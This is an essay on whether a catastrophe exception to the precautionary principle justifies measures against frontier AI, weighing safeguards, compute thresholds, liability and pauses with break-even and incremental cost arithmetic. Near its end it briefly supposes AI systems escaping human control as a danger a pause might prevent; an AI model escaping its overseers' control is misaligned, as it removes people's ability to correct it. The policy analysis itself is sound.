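# What a Catastrophe Exception Permits: Proportionate Measures for Frontier AI

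## What is the catastrophe exception, and what does it leave open?

The precautionary principle is the view that a government may restrict an activity before anyone has proven that it does harm. Regulators around the world have applied some form of it for decades, mostly to health and the environment, and people now argue about applying it to artificial intelligence. Two of its American critics, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer, reject it as a general rule but still allow precaution against catastrophes. This is the catastrophe exception. It is relevant to frontier models (AI models at or near the highest level of general capability of their time) because some people believe AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

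### The principle and the paralysis objection

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong versions, and the dispute is over the strong ones. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to put off cost-effective measures. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls weak versions like this one unobjectionable. People buy smoke detectors without proof that there will be a fire. Strong versions restrict an activity until someone shows it to be safe. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 says that an activity "should not proceed" if its potential adverse effects are not fully understood. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by environmentalists in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and does not limit the rule to serious or irreversible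 damage.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls strong versions of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing". Precautions create risks too, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option, including inaction.

A precaution can do harm by taking away a benefit. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from people who need them. A precaution can also push people towards a substitute with dangers of its own, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. And because richer societies tend to be healthier, an expensive rule may cause deaths by making people poorer.

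The Clinton administration, for example, wanted to cut the legal limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, at a cost of over $200 million a year. On a worst-case estimate, the old limit might kill more than 100 people a year; on a low estimate, the new one would save six. Sunstein cites three estimates of how much regulatory spending causes one death through lost income: $7 million, $15 million and $50 million. At those rates, the new limit would itself cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. Higher water prices might also drive some households to private wells, which hold high levels of arsenic. Someone who refuses to take any chance with lives therefore can neither keep the old limit nor adopt the new one.

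Sunstein does not endorse any of the three figures, and he notes that researchers dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths. His argument doesn't require that link to be well established, because the strong principle counts speculative harms and so must count these deaths too. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the hazards in a situation. For instance, they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and they focus on a bad outcome without asking how likely it is.

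According to the OECD's *The PP and innovation*, the objection that the precautionary principle causes paralysis applies especially where officials use it for yes-or-no decisions. That seems right, because a ban gives up all the benefits of a technology, while a duty to run tests or report accidents gives up few of them. Even a light duty imposes some burden, though, so the objection still applies to it with less force.

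### Uncertainty and maximin

Sunstein concedes that a society may sensibly spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. The trouble is that the worst disasters are often ones that have never happened, and there is then no record from which to work out the odds. The economist Frank Knight wrote about this problem in 1921, and it carries his name. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defines Knightian uncertainty as a situation in which people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. (If they can do both, they face risk; if they cannot even say what might happen, they face ignorance.)

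His illustration is an urn of 250 balls. You win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and pay $1,000 if you draw a green one, but nobody will tell you how many there are of each. In intermediate cases, which he calls bounded uncertainty, experts might be able to say only that the chance of a disaster is between 1% and 5%. He considers AI a possible case of full uncertainty. He sees no basis for saying that the chance of AI producing horrific harm within 50 years is 10% rather than 60%.

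Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because we can infer those probabilities from their choices. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer odds from the choices of his two Labradors, yet the dogs can still face uncertainty. We can learn from a choice what the chooser guessed, but not how likely the event is or whether a regulator ought to act on the guess. Sunstein does concede that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare" and that regulators mostly face the bounded kind.

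One rule for choosing when you have no probabilities at all is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings you either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks B because a slap is better than a bullet. Written as a formula, it picks the option $a$ with the highest value of $\min_s u(a,s)$, where $s$ runs over the possible outcomes and $u$ measures how good each one is.

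That formula includes neither probabilities nor best cases. Adding probabilities can change the answer. If A's $100 and B's slap each have a 99.99999% chance, A looks like the better bet. Ignoring the best case causes problems even when the probabilities are unknown. Sunstein imagines a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million at worst, and maximin favours the ban. He also imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, each of which it could eliminate at a high price. If it follows maximin, it pays to eliminate them and may have nothing left for dangers it knows are 90% likely.

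The political philosopher John Rawls, who wrote the influential defence of the maximin rule, reserved it for cases where the chooser has no usable probabilities, the rejected options could have outcomes he can hardly accept, and he cares little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible.

The condition about gains is the difficult one for AI. Sunstein expects that a society which eliminated the worst-case scenarios of AI would also lose "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety, and most people care about those. But the size of the loss depends on the measure. If a test delays a model by a few weeks, the loss is small and maximin recommends the test almost trivially, just as anyone would pay $1 to be rid of an uncertain catastrophe. If a government stops development for good, society gives up most of what AI could bring, and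 Rawls's argument no longer applies. So maximin cannot settle how cautious to be about AI in general, and each measure has to be considered separately.

### Two wordings of the exception

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) proposed replacing the precautionary principle with several narrower ideas, including close attention to costs and benefits and, for the most serious risks, an Anti-Catastrophe Principle. In the chapter *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he applies this principle to "catastrophic risks to which probabilities cannot be assigned" and adds that regulators facing such risks may do best to follow maximin. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) renamed it the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which it makes sense to take special precautions against the worst cases when a catastrophe is possible.

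Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, champions "permissionless innovation", the idea that society does best when inventors need nobody's approval in advance. He describes the precautionary principle as a "mother, may I" approach to policy. He states his exception in the institute's interview *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, where he says there are "higher grounds" for some variant of the precautionary principle when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

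Thierer's wording requires a harm to be highly probable, while Sunstein's 2005 wording is for harms whose probability nobody can state. Calling a harm highly probable is already an estimate of its probability, so a risk that fits one wording, read strictly, will tend not to fit the other. Frontier AI fits Sunstein's better, and by 2024 he was using AI as an example himself. Under Thierer's wording, a sceptic can object that the harm is neither immediate nor demonstrably likely. In the R Street Institute interview, Thierer separates genuinely harmful technologies, such as weaponised robots, from tools that merely bring new risks, and he warns against policy that treats "hypothetical worst-case scenarios" as the norm.

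Even if frontier AI qualifies under both, that establishes only that governments may take some precaution before anyone has proven the harm. In his 2024 essay, Sunstein finds "strong protective measures" reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he lists AI among the cases. He does not say which measures. Thierer's "some sort of variant" is vaguer still. A householder who fears fire can buy a smoke detector, take out insurance or give up cooking, and even a well-founded fear is not enough to choose among them. The paralysis objection also still applies within the exception, since giving up cooking has drawbacks that a smoke detector does not.

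### The measures in dispute

In the autumn of 2026 this became an open political dispute. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. President Trump answered a day later that he did not want to lose the American lead over China, as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. On 29 September he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). His argument about China is Sunstein's point about substitutes applied to geopolitics, because the precaution creates a side risk that a rival gets ahead.

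The positions on actual measures are closer together than the slogans. Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leading companies on the same day he made that promise. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by early December six of them had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He wants Congress to make testing mandatory. Trump still holds to his main point, that nobody can put a brake on AI development, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

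People who accept that some precaution is in order can still disagree about four kinds of measure:

- Targeted safeguards are duties aimed at one identified path to catastrophe, which leave development otherwise free. An example would be a duty to check, before release, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.
- A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply. It determines who has to comply, and lawmakers can attach almost any duty to it. Thierer calls the effort to limit computing power a "war on computation".
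- Liability makes developers pay for harm after the event. Under strict liability they pay whether or not they were careless. A company that could not pay the damages for a catastrophe (lawyers call it judgment-proof) has less reason to fear them, and compulsory insurance is meant to repair that.
- A pause halts some AI development for a limited time, while a moratorium has no end date and lifts only when stated conditions are met. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June 2026, is a moratorium in this sense. As NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) describes it, construction of new data centres would stop until legislation protects the public against the dangers of AI. The bill has not become law.

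Political programmes usually mix these. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that combines mandatory reporting of AI incidents, liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. It also reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. A government could use a power to halt deployment immediately or hold it back until a trigger occurs. A trigger is an observable event or test result, named in advance, that brings a stronger measure into force.

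## What must a measure against catastrophe still prove?

When an American agency proposes an expensive rule, its economists usually have to compare the costs with the benefits. An opponent can then demand that the agency prove the harm is real, say how probable it is, show that the benefits exceed the costs, and show that no cheaper rule would do as well. An opponent of the stricter arsenic limit, for instance, could ask whether arsenic at 50 parts per billion kills anyone, how many people it kills, whether saving them is worth over $200 million a year, and whether a cheaper change to the water supply would save just as many.

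The catastrophe exception lifts the demand for proof, because nobody can wait to see whether a technology will end civilisation. Gardiner insists that the danger must still be credible. For AI, a regulator might meet that condition by describing the steps by which a model could help someone release a deadly virus, and testing how many of those steps current models can assist with.

The exception excuses regulators from giving a probability only to the extent that it is unknown, and they usually know something about it. Suppose experts agree that the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05% but cannot say where in that range. Sunstein concedes that a regulator who followed maximin without qualification could then have to eliminate the danger at any cost, even though every probability in the range is small. Regulators should still take into account what the experts know about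 the odds.

If the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, nobody can calculate a precaution's expected benefits or show that they exceed its costs. Regulators who invoke the exception may therefore act without a benefit figure, or with one that falls below the costs on a central estimate. They must still consider the measure's costs.

The demand for the cheapest means survives intact. This is the test of cost-effectiveness, which a measure passes if it reaches a given reduction in risk by the least costly route, and it is the easiest of the four to apply in ignorance. Let $p$ be the unknown probability of a catastrophe, $L$ the loss it would cause, $r$ the share of the risk that a measure removes and $C$ the cost of the measure. The net benefit is then

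$$r\,p\,L - C.$$

If two measures remove the same share of the risk, $r\,p\,L$ is the same for both, and the cheaper one is better whatever the value of $p$. Regulators still need to know how effective the measures are relative to each other, because if the more expensive one also removes more of the risk, the choice depends on $p$ again.

### Sunstein's four qualifications

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein attached four qualifications to his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Regulators must count all the risks, including those the precaution creates, choose the least costly means, and consider who bears the burden. They must also weigh the costs themselves, although he allows a large margin of safety (protection beyond what expected losses alone would justify) where probabilities are unknown.

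Side risks weigh most heavily against drastic precautions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposals for controlling technologies that could destroy civilisation include surveillance strong enough for the authorities to stop destructive acts before they happen. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, objects that such a system might not prevent the catastrophe and would open the way to highly repressive states. He cites an analyst who counts global totalitarianism as an existential risk. Such surveillance could also scare scientists away from research that would make the world safer, because the authorities cannot watch only the dangerous work.

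Nobody can put a probability on global totalitarianism either. If regulators may act against an AI catastrophe without proof, they can hardly demand proof of a side risk that is just as grave. Yet if they accept every speculative drawback without proof, the paralysis objection returns. A workable compromise is to require no more proof of catastrophic side risks than of the original catastrophe, and to treat lesser ones as ordinary drawbacks, which need ordinary evidence. Thierer's broadest claim, that blocking innovation creates existential risks by depriving society of protective technologies, is then a serious argument against stopping AI development but a weak one against a short test.

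The qualification about burdens matters because two measures with the same total cost can fall on different people. A compulsory test that costs $5 million would hardly affect a company that spends billions on training, but it might put a small one out of business. If a rule slows down medical uses of AI, the burden falls on sick people. Regulators who take this qualification seriously would look for an exemption or a subsidy before giving up on the measure.

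To show that costs matter in themselves, Sunstein compares two ways of ending a catastrophic danger. In one, each country pays $10 million. In the other, living standards fall by half. The first would cost about $1.9 billion across the 193 members of the United Nations, and it would be foolish to insist on knowing the probability of the danger before paying that. Halving living standards would itself be a disaster. If poverty also shortens lives, as research on regulatory costs and deaths suggests, the precaution would kill a great many people, creating a side risk on the same scale as the danger.

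The contrast resolves only the extreme cases. Most of the disputed measures for frontier AI fall between them. For these measures, the margin of safety calls for regulators to spend more than a cautious accounting of costs and benefits would support, but it doesn't specify how much more.

### When does maximin make sense?

Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances. He thought its three conditions (no usable probabilities, intolerable alternatives and little interest in further gains) support it best in combination. Sunstein compares such circumstances to a "negative freeroll", a bet you can lose but cannot really win, so there is no reason to take it however small the chance of losing.

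Gardiner argues that climate change comes close enough. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage may be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions, at least compared with the damage. Sunstein disputes the last point. Following maximin on climate change would require governments to spend an enormous amount immediately, and he expects this would make energy much more expensive and increase unemployment and poverty. A cost the world economy can manage may still matter a great deal to the people who bear it. The same dispute arises over AI, where the harms would be delayed medicines and lost income.

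Past uses of maximin give further reason for care. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for it, and the social theorist Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look "badly out of date". He believes strict regulation of modified crops could have deprived very poor people of a cheap source of food, the kind of loss that someone focused on the worst case is likely to miss.

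He therefore asks regulators to consider how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. In his example, one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5, another has a best outcome of 15 and a worst outcome of −6, and nobody knows the probabilities. Maximin selects the first, more cautious option because −5 is better than −6. If 15 is much better than 10 and people would barely notice the difference between −5 and −6, the cautious choice gives up a lot for very little. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, caution becomes much more attractive.

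Some algebra shows why the size of the gap matters so much. Suppose the best outcome has the same probability $q$ under both options. The cautious option is then worth $10q - 5(1-q) = 15q - 5$ on average, and the bolder one is worth $15q - 6(1-q) = 21q - 6$, so the bolder one is better whenever $q$ is above one in six. If the bolder option's worst outcome is −1,000 instead of −6, it is better only when $q$ is above 99.5%. Even someone who has no idea what $q$ is can see that the bolder option is a decent gamble with −6 and a reckless one with −1,000.

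Sunstein's advice to regulators follows the same logic. Maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, their potential gains do not differ hugely, and caution does not require great sacrifice. If the worst cases are about equally bad and one option has a far better best case, he would consider the opposite rule, maximax, which selects the option with the best possible outcome.

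Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it will probably leave people worse off, but names four conditions under which it becomes attractive. Two add nothing to ordinary cost-benefit analysis: the worst case is very bad and not improbable, or it is highly improbable but so bad that preventing it is still worth the money. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and a "fat tail", which means that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. In the last two cases, he sees a difficulty if removing the danger also removes very large gains. He adds that some technologies offer a small or unknown chance of an extraordinary benefit, which he calls a "miracle" and treats as the mirror image of a worst case.

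AI is an awkward case for any of these rules because people associate both the miracle and the catastrophe with the same systems. A model with enough knowledge of biology to speed up drug discovery may also be able to help someone make a weapon. Whether caution means giving up the miracle therefore depends again on whether the measure stops such models or only tests them first.

### Sunstein on AI in 2024

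After all these warnings, Sunstein's 2024 essay surprisingly ends by defending strong protective measures, despite the "extraordinary gains" at stake in AI. He says "well, so be it" of the risk of overdoing it.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because governments can reduce a danger without eliminating it. Testing models before release or protecting them from theft would make some of the disasters less likely and preserve most of the gains. Sunstein also defends strong measures only when waiting would be imprudent. Waiting can have option value, because it keeps a choice open until more is known, but people may suffer harm in the meantime. He points out that regulators can seldom calculate which consideration weighs more, because they would need the information they are waiting for.

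"So be it" is a looser standard than the qualification that costs matter as such. On its own it would excuse almost any excess. An opponent of strong measures can fairly object that a government cannot dismiss a mistake that leaves millions of people poorer. Sunstein would presumably answer that a regulator has to look at the losses before saying "so be it". He admits that in the hardest cases decision theory cannot tell anyone what to do, and that someone has to make a judgement.

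### Thierer's preferred responses

In his 2023 study, which deals mostly with international control, Thierer asks whether each proposal is practical and whether it could create a different and even bigger existential risk. The second question corresponds to Sunstein's qualification about side risks. Sunstein's list does not name practicality, although an unworkable measure can hardly be cost-effective.

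Thierer words his exception more broadly in the study than in the interview with his institute, where a harm had to be both highly probable and catastrophic. In the study, precaution is most justifiable when harms are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or" directly threatening to life and limb. Under that wording, frontier AI could qualify because the harm would be catastrophic, even if nobody can show that it is likely. He treats autonomous weapons this way, calling their risks tangible, irreversible and catastrophic and accepting that some precautionary regulation may be necessary, without claiming that a disaster is probable.

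Thierer never formally ranks his responses, but he clearly puts constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies first. He favours soft law next, meaning informal rules, norms and agreements, such as the voluntary framework for managing AI risks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. He would consider an international organisation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that audits developers and gives a seal of approval to those who follow best practice. He also wants governments to make more use of existing tools, such as transparency laws, whistleblower protection and rules requiring sellers to know their customers.

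Harder measures come last. Treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses, and a government may have to act alone or with one partner if a threat to national security is clear and immediate. He rejects a global regulator as unwise and unlikely to work, and considers pauses and bans largely futile because many countries would not agree to them.

Within a country, Thierer would reserve precaution for particular uses that pose serious risks, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. Bronwyn Howell, a policy scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, likewise argues for regulating specific applications of AI. Regulators who know what a system is for can list what might go wrong and compare it with the benefits. They can check a diagnostic tool against patient outcomes without guessing at everything a general-purpose model might do. This makes it possible again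 to meet several demands of ordinary review.

Rules on applications leave a gap for catastrophes. A terrorist who persuades a general-purpose chatbot to help with a weapon is not using an application that any regulator has approved, and a thief who steals a model can put it to any use. Even if laws against terrorism and theft already cover these people, a precaution is meant to prevent the crime, and the company that trains the model may be the only one able to do that.

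Soft law raises a similar difficulty under the cost-effectiveness test. A voluntary standard costs less than a law, but it is the cheaper means to the same end only if it reduces the danger as much, and the developers most likely to cause a disaster may be the ones who ignore it. Thierer makes the same argument against treaties. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly developed biological weapons on a massive scale. Cheats have even less to fear from a norm without legal force. He can reply that soft law may be the only option available. That is plausible between rival states but less plausible within one country, where the legislature can pass a binding law. The voluntary accord that Trump signed with the leading AI companies in September 2026 is close to what Thierer recommends, and anyone who thinks it inadequate has to say what a statute would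 add and at what cost.

Thierer finds some reassurance in history. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end before the end of the century unless the world united under a single government. No such government emerged, and the catastrophe did not happen. This is good evidence against extreme predictions but weaker evidence against precaution, because governments did adopt treaties, inspections and controls on nuclear material. Thierer himself says nobody can tell how much of the success came from these efforts and how much from the expense of building nuclear weapons.

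### Two objections to the cost tests

If a precaution has to be cheap, well aimed and free of serious side effects, the exception may seem to permit only what everyone would do anyway. Sunstein considers this charge of triviality as an objection to maximin, and ranks it the weakest of the four he discusses. He agrees that people should obviously remove an uncertain danger if doing so costs them nothing. But he answers that real disputes are rarely like that, because people argue about a policy when removing the danger would cost money and create other risks.

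That answer keeps maximin from being trivial by applying it to cases where people do care about the gains, but Rawls's defence of maximin fails in those cases. The catastrophe exception as a whole is in a better position, because it changes the result in an ordinary kind of case. Suppose a rule would require developers of frontier models to guard them against theft, at a cost of $200 million a year, and nobody can say how likely a theft is to end in catastrophe. In an ordinary review, the agency would have no benefit figure to set against the $200 million, and opponents could defeat the rule by pointing that out. Under the exception, the agency may adopt the rule if the danger is credible, no cheaper rule protects as well, and the rule creates no comparable danger. Opponents then have to find a cheaper alternative or a serious side risk, which is harder than pointing out that nobody has proven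 the harm.

The other objection is that nobody can weigh costs against an unknown danger without implicitly assuming a probability. Someone who would pay $1 billion but not $100 billion to prevent a $1 trillion loss acts as if the chance of that loss were between 0.1% and 10%. An economist of Friedman's school would say that the regulator is therefore assuming a probability and should state it so that others can criticise it.

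Sunstein replies that such a number need not reflect any knowledge, and he quotes an example of Elster's. A political scientist who was pressed for it would give some probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the figure. Regulators also can't get sound odds by treating every outcome as equally likely, a method philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein thinks the method arbitrary, and its results do depend on how the outcomes are divided. If the outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, catastrophe gets a probability of one half. If someone splits "no catastrophe" into large benefits and modest ones, the figure falls to one third, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

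Economists made a related objection to Rawls, arguing that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the chooser knows probabilities that he in fact lacks. He grants that it could succeed when the chooser knows a range of probabilities and all of them are small.

Sunstein also replies that regulators can do a crude kind of cost-benefit analysis using only the sizes of the outcomes. If two options offer similar gains and only one could end in disaster, they can reject that one without knowing the odds. They do need to know roughly how much worse each outcome is than the others, since a ranking from best to worst would not distinguish −6 from −1,000. Sunstein admits that such comparisons can be hard, for example between the deaths in a pandemic and a huge expenditure on controlling it.

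This reply works for lopsided choices, such as paying $10 million a country to avert a catastrophe. As the cost of a precaution approaches the size of the harm, the decision depends increasingly on how likely the harm is, and in those cases the objection is sound. Even requiring that a threat be credible involves a rough probability, because dismissing a threat as unrealistic means judging it too unlikely to matter. Defenders of the exception would do better to admit this. Regulators can often give an honest upper or lower limit for a risk even when any single figure would be invented. With such limits they can use break-even analysis, which calculates how much a measure must reduce a risk for its benefits to equal its costs.

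## How much may be spent when nobody knows the odds?

Break-even analysis follows from the formula for a precaution's net benefit, $r\,p\,L - C$, where $L$ is the loss from the catastrophe and $C$ the cost of the precaution. Let $\Delta$ stand for $r\,p$, the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the catastrophe. The precaution then pays if

$$\Delta > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Nobody needs a probability to work out $C/L$. The regulator calculates it first and then judges whether the precaution could plausibly do that much.

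The imaginary $200-million-a-year rule against the theft of frontier models would break even against a $1 trillion disaster if it lowered the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. Nobody can measure that reduction directly, but people can argue about its parts. If regulators expect one successful theft every ten years without the rule, and think the rule would stop half of them, it prevents one theft every 20 years. Its benefits then exceed its cost if more than one stolen model in 250 would lead to the disaster. An engineer and a terrorism expert could usefully debate whether the share is that high.

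A measure can't remove more risk than there is, so its cost divided by the loss, $C/L$, is also the lowest probability of catastrophe at which it could be worth its cost. A $10 billion measure against a $1 trillion disaster must lower the probability by at least one percentage point. If experts put the risk between 1% and 5%, the measure must remove all of it at the low end and a fifth at the high end. A measure that halves the risk is worth its cost if the risk is above 2%.

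Sunstein's 2024 essay recommends break-even analysis for bounded uncertainty, and its two examples are easier than these. In the first, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, with no odds for any point in the range. In the second, a new technology (he suggests fracking, or certain uses of AI) does $500 million of harm and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. The rule should go ahead and banning the technology would be a mistake, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost or harm. Regulators therefore don't have to judge which benefits are plausible. The theft rule is harder because its benefit might be close to zero.

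He admits that the method fails under pure Knightian uncertainty. He imagines a technology with benefits of $900 million and a wide range of exceptionally serious harms to which nobody can assign probabilities. In another case, the harms and the benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion or much more, and the possible harms include human extinction. Someone could still calculate $C/L$ for a precaution against such a technology, but a threshold of one in 5,000 is useful only to a person who has some idea whether the true probability is higher.

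Richard Posner, an American judge who helped to found the economic analysis of law, used what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He divided what society already spends on preventing a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause, which gives the probability that the spending implies. In his illustration, $1 billion spent against a $100 billion loss implies a probability of 1%. If independent estimates of the probability are far higher, society may be spending too little.

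Posner considered this only a clue. The right amount to spend depends on how much each additional dollar reduces the expected loss. Suppose the true probability in his illustration is 10%, so that the expected loss is $10 billion. Spending the full $10 billion could still be wasteful, because the first $1 billion may cut the expected loss to $500 million and leave nothing further worth buying.

### Putting a price on the loss

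Most of the loss in a catastrophe would be lives. American agencies put a dollar value on these using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate these figures from surveys and from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The official figure tends to rise with prices and incomes, and a higher figure would slightly lower the break-even points for loss of life.

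Valued at $11.8 million each, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of about $3.9 quadrillion ($3,900 trillion). The table shows how much measures of three sizes must reduce the probability to break even.

| Cost of the measure | Against a $1 trillion disaster | Against the death of everyone in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 39 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 390,000 |
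| $1 trillion | certain disaster to no risk at all | 1 in 3,900 |

The $3.9 quadrillion figure makes sense only as a multiplier for small changes in risk, since it is well over 100 times what the American economy produces in a year and nobody could pay it. For one American, removing a 1-in-3,900 chance of death is worth about $3,000 at the official rate, which is also that person's share of a $1 trillion bill. Many people would consider that a fair price. The method breaks down for large risks, because a person facing a 50% chance of death can't pay $5.9 million they don't have.

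The test is demanding for ordinary disasters. A $1 trillion measure can't pay for itself by preventing a $1 trillion loss unless the disaster is otherwise certain. But almost any measure passes when the disaster is everyone's death. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all Americans can justify a $1 trillion pause by believing that it would remove about a fortieth of the danger. The same reasoning would approve a licensing scheme, a ban on large data centres and perhaps Bostrom's surveillance system. It doesn't help regulators choose among them because it compares each measure with doing nothing, and regulators nearly always have other options.

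### What does the next step buy?

Economists use an incremental test, in which regulators rank the options by cost and compare the extra cost of each step up with the extra risk it removes. If an option costs $\Delta C$ more than the next cheaper one and lowers the probability of catastrophe by a further $\Delta p$, it is worth choosing when $\Delta p \times L$ is greater than $\Delta C$, where $L$ is the loss from the catastrophe.

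In an invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 2% if no measures are taken. Targeted safeguards would cut it to 1.2% and cost $5 billion. A pause would cut it to 0.9% and cost $1 trillion.

| | Safeguards instead of nothing | Pause instead of nothing | Pause instead of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | $5 billion | $1 trillion | $995 billion |
| Risk removed | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |
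| Benefit if the loss is $100 trillion | $800 billion | $1.1 trillion | $300 billion |
| Benefit if the loss is $3.9 quadrillion | $31 trillion | $43 trillion | $12 trillion |

A loss of $100 trillion corresponds to about 8.5 million American deaths. At that level, the pause is better than doing nothing, because it provides $1.1 trillion of benefit for $1 trillion. But the safeguards deliver most of the same risk reduction for half a per cent of the money. The pause reduces the risk by only 0.3 percentage points more, which is worth $300 billion, and it costs $995 billion more. If the catastrophe would kill everyone in the country, the same 0.3 points would be worth about $12 trillion, and the pause would be well worth the extra cost.

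The two options tie when the loss is about $330 trillion, or 28 million American deaths. People who agree on every probability in the example can still disagree about the pause if one is picturing an engineered epidemic that kills a few million people and another is picturing extinction. The example also assumes that both measures work against the same disaster. If the safeguards mostly prevent biological attacks and the pause mostly prevents AI systems from escaping human control, regulators would have to run the test separately for each danger.

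The margin of safety that Sunstein allows can apply here too. If the loss is $300 trillion, the extra 0.3 points are worth $900 billion, slightly less than they cost, and a cautious government could reasonably choose the pause anyway. If the loss is $100 trillion, they cost over three times what they are worth, and allowing a margin that large would justify nearly any measure.

Now suppose the pause creates a side risk of 0.4 percentage points, perhaps because a foreign rival with weaker precautions takes the lead. The total risk is then 1.3% under the pause and 1.2% under the safeguards. Because the pause is riskier and costs $995 billion more, no valuation of the loss can justify it, and a higher valuation makes it look worse. If the loss is valued at $3.9 quadrillion, the extra 0.1 points of risk add an expected loss of $3.9 trillion to the $995 billion.

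The pause would still be better than doing nothing, since it would cut the risk from 2% to 1.3%. An advocate and an opponent could both quote correct figures by comparing the pause with different alternatives. At a loss of $3.9 quadrillion, the pause beats the safeguards if its side risk is below about 0.27 percentage points, so the dispute is over whether the side risk is nearer 0.1 or 0.4. This assumes that the side risk would be as deadly as the original catastrophe. If it would do only half as much damage, 0.4 points of it count as 0.2, and the pause is again the better choice.

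### Two estimates of what governments should spend

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, even if they count only the benefits to their own citizens. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

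They then price a package of precautions for the United States, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear danger, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If the government pays all the costs at the start and gets all the benefit ten years later, discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

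These assumptions are deliberately unfavourable. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. They also point out that a measure costing $1 trillion for a 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone on the unfavourable assumptions, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

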